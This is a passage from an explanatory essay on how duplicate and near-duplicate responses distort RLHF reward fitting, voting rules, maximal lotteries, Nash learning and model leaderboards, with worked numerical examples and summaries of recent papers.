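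The theory also assumes many comparisons for every pair of responses. In practice, developers often generate two new responses for each comparison, as in the Paris experiment, so each response appears only once and its observed win rate is either 0 or 1. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses into clusters and treating each cluster as one candidate. This would give each candidate more data, but they haven't tested the approach, and near-duplicates could still end up in different clusters. Clustering also brings back a sharp cutoff, since a small edit can move a response from one cluster to another.

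### Other weights for crowded items

Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, developed a different set of weights. Their main application is benchmarks that average a model's scores over many tasks, where several similar tasks can dominate the total. They ask for weights with these properties:

- Every item has a positive weight.
- Items in symmetrical positions have equal weights.
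- Two items that are very close together have nearly equal weights.
- Moving the items slightly changes the weights only slightly.
- Adding a near-copy hardly affects the weights of items beyond a fixed distance.

The Voronoi weights of Procaccia and colleagues fail several of these tests. In the unit square, (1, 1) and its copy receive 0.025 and 0.395 although they are neighbours. As the copy moves along the edge towards (1, 1), it receives almost all of the pair's weight, but once the two coincide, the tie rule gives them equal shares. This uneven split matters less for rewards than for benchmarks. Near-copies have almost the same win rates against everything else, so with representative data the fit depends almost entirely on their joint weight. With sparse data, however, an attacker could insert a copy that takes nearly all the weight from the original, and the original's comparisons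 would then hardly count.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer instead draw a ball of radius *r* around each item. Every point covered by at least one ball counts equally, and its weight is split evenly among the items whose balls contain it. An item's final weight is its share of the total. They prove that these weights have all five properties in ordinary Euclidean space. The method needs no outer reference space, but the user still has to supply the distance and the radius. Computing the weights exactly takes too long, but random sampling can approximate them. In the simplest version, the number of random points needed for each item grows roughly with the square of the number of items and doesn't depend on the dimension.

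Their guarantee concerns the weights, not a learned reward, and wouldn't automatically carry over to RLHF. Suppose two items lie on a line at distance *r* from each other, so each has a weight of 0.5. Adding a copy of one, however close, lowers the other's weight to about 0.44, because three items now share votes that two shared before. The proof for the weighted MLE needs the weights of all other responses to stay nearly fixed, but with these weights, that can fail whenever another response lies within 2*r* of the copied one.

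### Sampling more varied responses

Developers can also try to prevent repetition when they generate the candidate responses. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely. They do this by asking one model for four responses at once "that represent diverse values".

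The researchers measured how often a set of four responses included at least one that expressed a given kind of value. With independent sampling, averaged across 21 models, 15% of sets included a response with traditional values and 30% included one with survival values, which stress economic and physical security. The new prompt raised these figures to 60% and 53%. Several standard training methods also learned preferences for such values better from the more varied sets, even compared with responses sampled from all 21 models. The researchers used the approach to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by annotators in five countries.

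This can add answers that are missing from the candidate set, which weighting can't do. But it doesn't guarantee independence of clones. If two of the four responses are paraphrases of each other, the standard fit still counts both in full.

### Lowering the reward of repeated responses

Some recent methods discount repetition later, when the language model trains against a finished reward. Many build on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several responses to a prompt and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. *DRA-GRPO* (2025), a method for mathematical reasoning, gives a response less reward the more it overlaps with the rest of its group. *Creative Priming* (2026) describes a variant that multiplies a response's quality score by its average distance from the others. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement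 for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) adds a bonus for distance from the group's centre but removes it when all the responses are too similar, so a group of only near-duplicates gets no correction.

These methods can make a model's output more varied, but they don't make the reward robust to clones. They start from scores that copies may already have distorted. Their adjusted rewards also conflict with the definition by design, because a copy of *x* in the group lowers the reward of *x*, however close the copy is.

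## Would a clone-independent voting rule solve the problem?

Weighting keeps the usual way of fitting a reward, which ranks responses by average win rate, but limits how much copies count towards the average. Developers could instead replace the average with a voting rule that is unaffected by exact copies, such as ranked pairs or Schulze's rule. They would not need to choose an embedding or a distance, because these rules use only people's preferences. But they would have to decide where in training to apply the rule, and near-duplicates could still distort the result when some annotators rank another response between them.

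### Where a vote could take place

Conitzer and colleagues propose holding the vote either before training the reward model or when the system answers a user. In the first version, a jury replaces the single annotator. Each juror ranks the candidate responses to a prompt, and a voting rule combines the rankings. Developers then train the reward model on the combined ranking and leave the rest of RLHF unchanged.

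The second version simulates the voters. Developers train a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a response, then choose simulated voters whose characteristics represent the people the system affects. When a user sends a prompt, the system samples several responses, predicts how each simulated voter would rate them and returns the winner. Developers could also hold such votes in advance and train the language model to imitate the winners.

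Independence of clones suits the second version better, because the axiom prevents copies from changing which response wins, and a simulated vote uses only the winner. A reward model is trained on the whole ranking, which copies can still affect. Suppose the jury ranks the responses *a*, *c*, *b*, and developers record each response as beating everything below it. Counting a response's comparison with itself as a draw, the average win rates are 83%, 50% and 17%. If *c* appears ten times, *a* rises to 96% and *b* falls to 4%. The order is unchanged, but the gap between *a* and *b* grows from 67 percentage points to 92.

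### Ranked pairs, step by step

Conitzer and colleagues illustrate ranked pairs with 23 voters:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | *A B C* |
| 4 | *A C B* |
| 9 | *B C A* |
| 4 | *C A B* |
| 2 | *C B A* |

1. Compare every pair. *C* beats *A* by 15 to 8, *B* beats *C* by 13 to 10, and *A* beats *B* by 12 to 11.
2. Sort the results by margin, which gives *C* over *A* (7), *B* over *C* (3) and *A* over *B* (1).
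3. Accept them in that order, skipping any that would close a circle. The rule accepts the first two and skips the third.
4. Read off the ranking, which is *B*, *C*, *A*.

Borda's rule would elect *C*, with 25 points to *B*'s 24. If we add *B′*, which all 23 voters rank just below *B*, *B*'s Borda score rises to 47 and *C*'s to 35, so *B* wins instead. Under ranked pairs, *B* wins with or without *B′*. *B′* has the same results as *B* against *A* and *C*, so the new ranking is *B*, *B′*, *C*, *A*.

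### The Habermas Machine

The closest existing system to a simulated vote is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind built to help groups find common ground. Participants write down their opinions on a question, and a language model drafts 16 statements for the group. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and Schulze's rule picks one. The system repeats this to produce four statements. The participants rank these four themselves, and Schulze's rule picks the final one. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the designers chose Schulze's rule because it is independent of clones.

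The 5,734 participants in the experiments preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators. The essay *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* reports that the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to producing statements that groups endorsed. This is good evidence for voting with predicted preferences, but it doesn't isolate the effect of how Schulze's rule handles clones.

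Chooi and colleagues argue that independence of clones is the wrong goal here. Suppose the model drafts 99 neutral statements, which voters see as interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, Schulze's rule elects it, however many neutral drafts there are. Chooi and colleagues instead propose the proportional veto core, under which 30% of voters can block a statement if they all prefer more than 70% of the model's statements to it. In the example, any group of more than 1% of voters who prefer the neutral drafts could block the insult.

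Part of the problem in the example is majority rule, since the insult would also beat a single neutral statement. But the proposal also treats repetition as information, because it assumes that a rare statement is a fringe one. That is reasonable only if the frequency with which the model produces a statement should have that much influence. Under the same standard, more than 99% of voters would be needed to block the neutral statement, even if the model repeats it only because of how it was trained. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that voters must find the model's distribution of statements acceptable.

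### Maximal lotteries

Another approach is to choose a probability for each response instead of a single winner. Let the majority margin *M*(*y*, *z*) be the share of annotators who prefer *y* to *z*, minus the share who prefer *z* to *y*. A maximal lottery is a distribution *p* over the responses such that, for every other distribution *q*,

Σ *p*(*y*) *q*(*z*) *M*(*y*, *z*) ≥ 0

If one response is drawn from *p* and another from any distribution *q*, the average margin never favours *q*. At least one such *p* always exists. If one response beats all the others by majority, it gets probability 1.

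In the population of *a*, *b* and *c*, the majorities form a cycle. The margins are 0.28 for *a* over *b*, 0.28 for *b* over *c* and 0.10 for *c* over *a*. To be unbeatable, the lottery must break even against each response:

- Against *a*: 0.10 *p*(*c*) = 0.28 *p*(*b*)
- Against *b*: 0.28 *p*(*a*) = 0.28 *p*(*c*)
- Against *c*: 0.28 *p*(*b*) = 0.10 *p*(*a*)

The maximal lottery gives *a* a probability of about 0.42, *b* 0.15 and *c* 0.42. Adding an exact copy of *c* leaves the probabilities of *a* and *b* unchanged, and *c* and its copy share the 0.42. Duplicates change a Borda score because it is an average over the rivals on the list. A maximal lottery is instead chosen by how it does against its strongest possible rival, and a copy of *c* doesn't make that rival any stronger.

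*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) showed that maximal lotteries are the only method that meets two requirements. The first is composition consistency, which here means that a set of clones receives the total probability that a single one would have had, and that a vote among the clones divides it. The second is that if two groups of voters separately choose the same lottery, they also choose it when they vote together. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, have since proved the same result for finite electorates. No rule that picks winners without assigning probabilities can meet the second requirement and also be independent of clones, which is a reason to randomise if developers pool comparisons from several groups of annotators.

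### Training a model towards the lottery

Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to a language model. It doesn't fit a reward. It uses a model of pairwise preferences and looks for the policy π (the language model's distribution over responses) that does best against its toughest rival:

max over π, min over π′, of P(π beats π′)

Here P(π beats π′) is the probability that an annotator prefers a response from π to one from π′. In practice, the language model trains against responses from versions of itself.

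Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, prove that the solution is a maximal lottery, provided that indifferent annotators choose at random. The majority margin is then twice the win rate minus one, so a policy that maximises the worst-case win rate also maximises the worst-case margin. Halpern and colleagues add that this holds exactly only for a fixed prompt, a finite list of responses and no penalty for moving away from the base model.

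The experiments in *Jackpot!* used the small Gemma 2 2B model and 2,048 simulated comparisons of favourite colours. In the simulated population, 40% ranked the colours red, green, blue, and 60% ranked them blue, red, green. Standard RLHF trained the model to answer "red" almost every time, although most of the population preferred blue to red. Self-play preference optimisation, a form of Nash learning, trained it to answer "blue". When green was left out, both methods produced "blue".

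Maura-Rivero and colleagues present this as a test of independence of irrelevant alternatives, but red and green are also clones by Tideman's definition, because every simulated voter ranks green directly below red. Adding green reverses the RLHF result, just as adding *B′* reversed the Borda result in the 60/40 example. In a third test, the preferences of three equal groups of voters formed a cycle. Nash learning produced each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on green. These results match the theory closely, but the voters were simulated, the answers were single words, and no two answers were paraphrases.

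### What a near-duplicate does to the lottery

Halpern and colleagues warn that an approximate copy can affect a maximal lottery no matter how close it is to the original. Suppose *c′* is a paraphrase of *c* that every annotator values 0.02 more on the reward scale, so it wins 50.5% of comparisons with *c*. If they instead value it 0.02 less, it wins 49.5%.

| | No copy | *c′* slightly worse | Exact copy | *c′* slightly better |
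|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.421 |
| *b* | 0.151 | 0.151 | 0.151 | 0.154 |
| *c* | 0.425 | 0.425 | Any part of 0.425 | 0 |
| *c′* | – | 0 | The rest of 0.425 | 0.425 |

The split between the two paraphrases jumps from one extreme to the other, but their total hardly changes. A user would barely notice, since both mean the same thing.

The total is stable whenever the original list has only one maximal lottery. As *c′* gets closer to *c*, the margins approach those of a list with an exact copy, and every maximal lottery for that list gives *c* and its copy the same combined probability. The total can jump if the original list has a tie. Suppose the list contains only *b* and *c*, and each wins half the time. Every mixture of the two is then a maximal lottery, including an even split. If a paraphrase of *b* is added and beats each of them in 50.1% of comparisons,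 or by any other margin, it gets all the probability. Starting from the even split, the combined share of *b* and its paraphrase rises from a half to one.

Brandl and Brandt note that the lottery is always unique if the number of voters is odd and nobody is indifferent, so exact ties are easy to avoid. But when a response leads its rival by a single vote, a near-duplicate of the rival can overturn the result by winning just one more vote than the rival did, so the guarantee covers only extremely close copies.

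### An impossibility result for near-clones

Delemazure examines the same weakness in ordinary elections, using two measures of how close two candidates are to being clones. The first is the share of voters who don't rank the two next to each other. The second is the average number of candidates that voters rank between them. If one voter in ten ranks 98 candidates between the two and the rest rank them next to each other, the first measure is 0.1 and the second is 9.8.

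Delemazure proves that no rule that follows the majority in two-candidate races can be fully independent of near-clones by either measure, however close candidates must be to count as near-clones. The proof uses only three candidates. Suppose 500 voters rank them *a b c*, 500 rank them *c b a*, and one ranks them *a c b*. Then *b* and *c* are exact clones, and only one of the 1,001 voters ranks *c* between *a* and *b*.

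- If *a* wins, *b* should win once *a* leaves, but *c* beats *b* by 501 to 500.
- If *b* wins, *c* should win once *b* leaves, but *a* beats *c* by 501 to 500.
- If *c* wins, *b* should win once *c* leaves, but *a* beats *b* by 501 to 500.

With more voters, *a* and *b* can be arbitrarily close to being clones. The theorem also covers maximal lotteries, which give *a* probability 1 here but give *c* probability 1 when *a* is removed, so the combined probability of *a* and *b* falls from 1 to 0.

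A milder requirement is that at least one of the two near-clones can be removed without changing the result. Ranked pairs and Schulze's rule meet it with three candidates if there are no ties for first place. With four or more candidates they can fail it, but they still meet it if the number of voters is odd and the smallest group of candidates who each beat everyone outside the group has at most three members.

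This is consistent with the theorem that the weighted MLE is robust to approximate clones. The theorem limits how far scores can move, but a rule that picks one winner has to switch completely or not at all. If *a* and *b* have nearly equal scores, a tiny change within that limit can reverse their order. A developer who strongly optimises a language model for the weighted rewards can therefore still get an abrupt switch in what it writes.

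Delemazure suggests looking for randomised rules whose probabilities change only a little when a near-clone leaves. Random dictatorship, an old rule that picks a voter at random and elects that voter's favourite, already does this. When one of two near-clones leaves, the only voters whose support can move to an outsider are those who ranked an outsider between the two, so no outsider's probability changes by more than the share of such voters. The theorem doesn't apply to this rule because the rule doesn't follow the majority. However, a response that 5% of people rank first and everyone else finds offensive would appear 5% of the time.

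### How often near-clones matter on real ballots

Delemazure also tested four rules on real rankings, including 2,581 votes from the Habermas Machine experiments, in each of which five people ranked four statements. Exact clones appeared in 36.5% of these votes, compared with 17.3% of random rankings of the same size. None of 1,070 Scottish local elections contained any, although many had several candidates from one party. The table shows how often removing one of a pair of clones changed the result. It counts two options as near-clones if at most a fifth of voters ranked another option between them.

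| Rule | Exact clones, Habermas Machine | Near-clones, Habermas Machine | Near-clones, Scotland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 0% | 15% | 6% |
| Ranked pairs | 0% | 17% | 6% |
| Borda | 9% | 29% | 16% |
| Plurality | 9% | 27% | 16% |

The clone-independent rules therefore helped even where their guarantee didn't apply, though they were far from immune. The figures for the Habermas Machine are the most relevant to RLHF because people were ranking text that a model had written. But with only five voters, two statements count as near-clones when exactly one person ranks another statement between them, and statements can be adjacent on every ballot without being similar.

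### What voting would cost

Juries need much more data than ordinary RLHF, which often collects a single comparison for each pair of new responses. Eleven jurors ranking eight responses supply 308 pairwise judgements on one prompt. Simulated voters are cheaper, but the result depends on predictions that may be less accurate for some groups. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* gives the example of people who communicate most naturally in non-standard English or in other languages.

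Nash learning can use ordinary pairwise comparisons, but its preference model has to predict the results for pairs that nobody has judged. A language model trained with Nash learning may also give different answers to the same question. Conitzer and colleagues think this could be a benefit, because any single answer to a controversial question leaves out relevant considerations. But a maximal lottery randomises only when no response beats all the others. A response that 51% of annotators prefer to every alternative gets all the probability, so maximal lotteries don't give minorities the protection that the proportional veto core does.

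Lotteries do have an advantage unrelated to clones. Halpern and colleagues measure how far the average reward annotators get from a policy falls short of the highest average they could have had. When annotators choose very decisively between responses, the worst-case shortfall for a maximal lottery is at most about half that for RLHF, and no method that uses one comparison per annotator can guarantee a smaller shortfall.

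In practice, Nash learning also includes a penalty for moving away from the base model, and this brings back some influence for repetition. With a penalty of strength τ, the trained policy satisfies

π(*y*) ∝ π_base(*y*) × exp(P(*y* beats π) / τ)

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer *a* to *b*, and τ is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of *a* against *b* by 2.7. If the base model produces both equally often, *a* ends up with 73% of the probability. If it produces *b* 80% of the time, *a* ends up with only 40%, despite its majority. As in ordinary RLHF, dividing *b*'s base probability among exact paraphrases makes no difference, but any bias towards *b* in the base model partly remains after training.

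The penalty also has the benefit of removing the sudden jumps. If the base model produces *c* and the slightly better *c′* equally often, then with τ at 0.1 the trained model makes *c′* at most about 5% more likely than *c*, instead of giving *c′* all the probability. Developers who weaken the penalty to follow the majority more closely therefore make the result more sensitive to near-duplicates.

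### Clones in model rankings

Similar prompts can skew a leaderboard that ranks language models by their results on users' prompts, just as similar tasks can dominate a benchmark's average. Anyone can exploit this by submitting more prompts that suit a favoured model. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats evaluation as a game in which two players choose models and a third chooses prompts. The method looks for a joint distribution of choices in which no player could raise their expected payoff by always choosing the same model or prompt instead. A model's rating is the expected change in a player's payoff from switching to it. These changes are never positive, and the method makes the largest as low as possible, fixes it, and repeats this for the rest.

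Marris and colleagues prove that copying a model or a prompt leaves all existing ratings unchanged and gives the copy the same rating as the original. In a lottery, by contrast, copies share a fixed amount of probability. They argue that leaderboards could then include all the data, with no need to remove duplicates. However, the proof covers only exact copies, and an attacker could easily reword each prompt.
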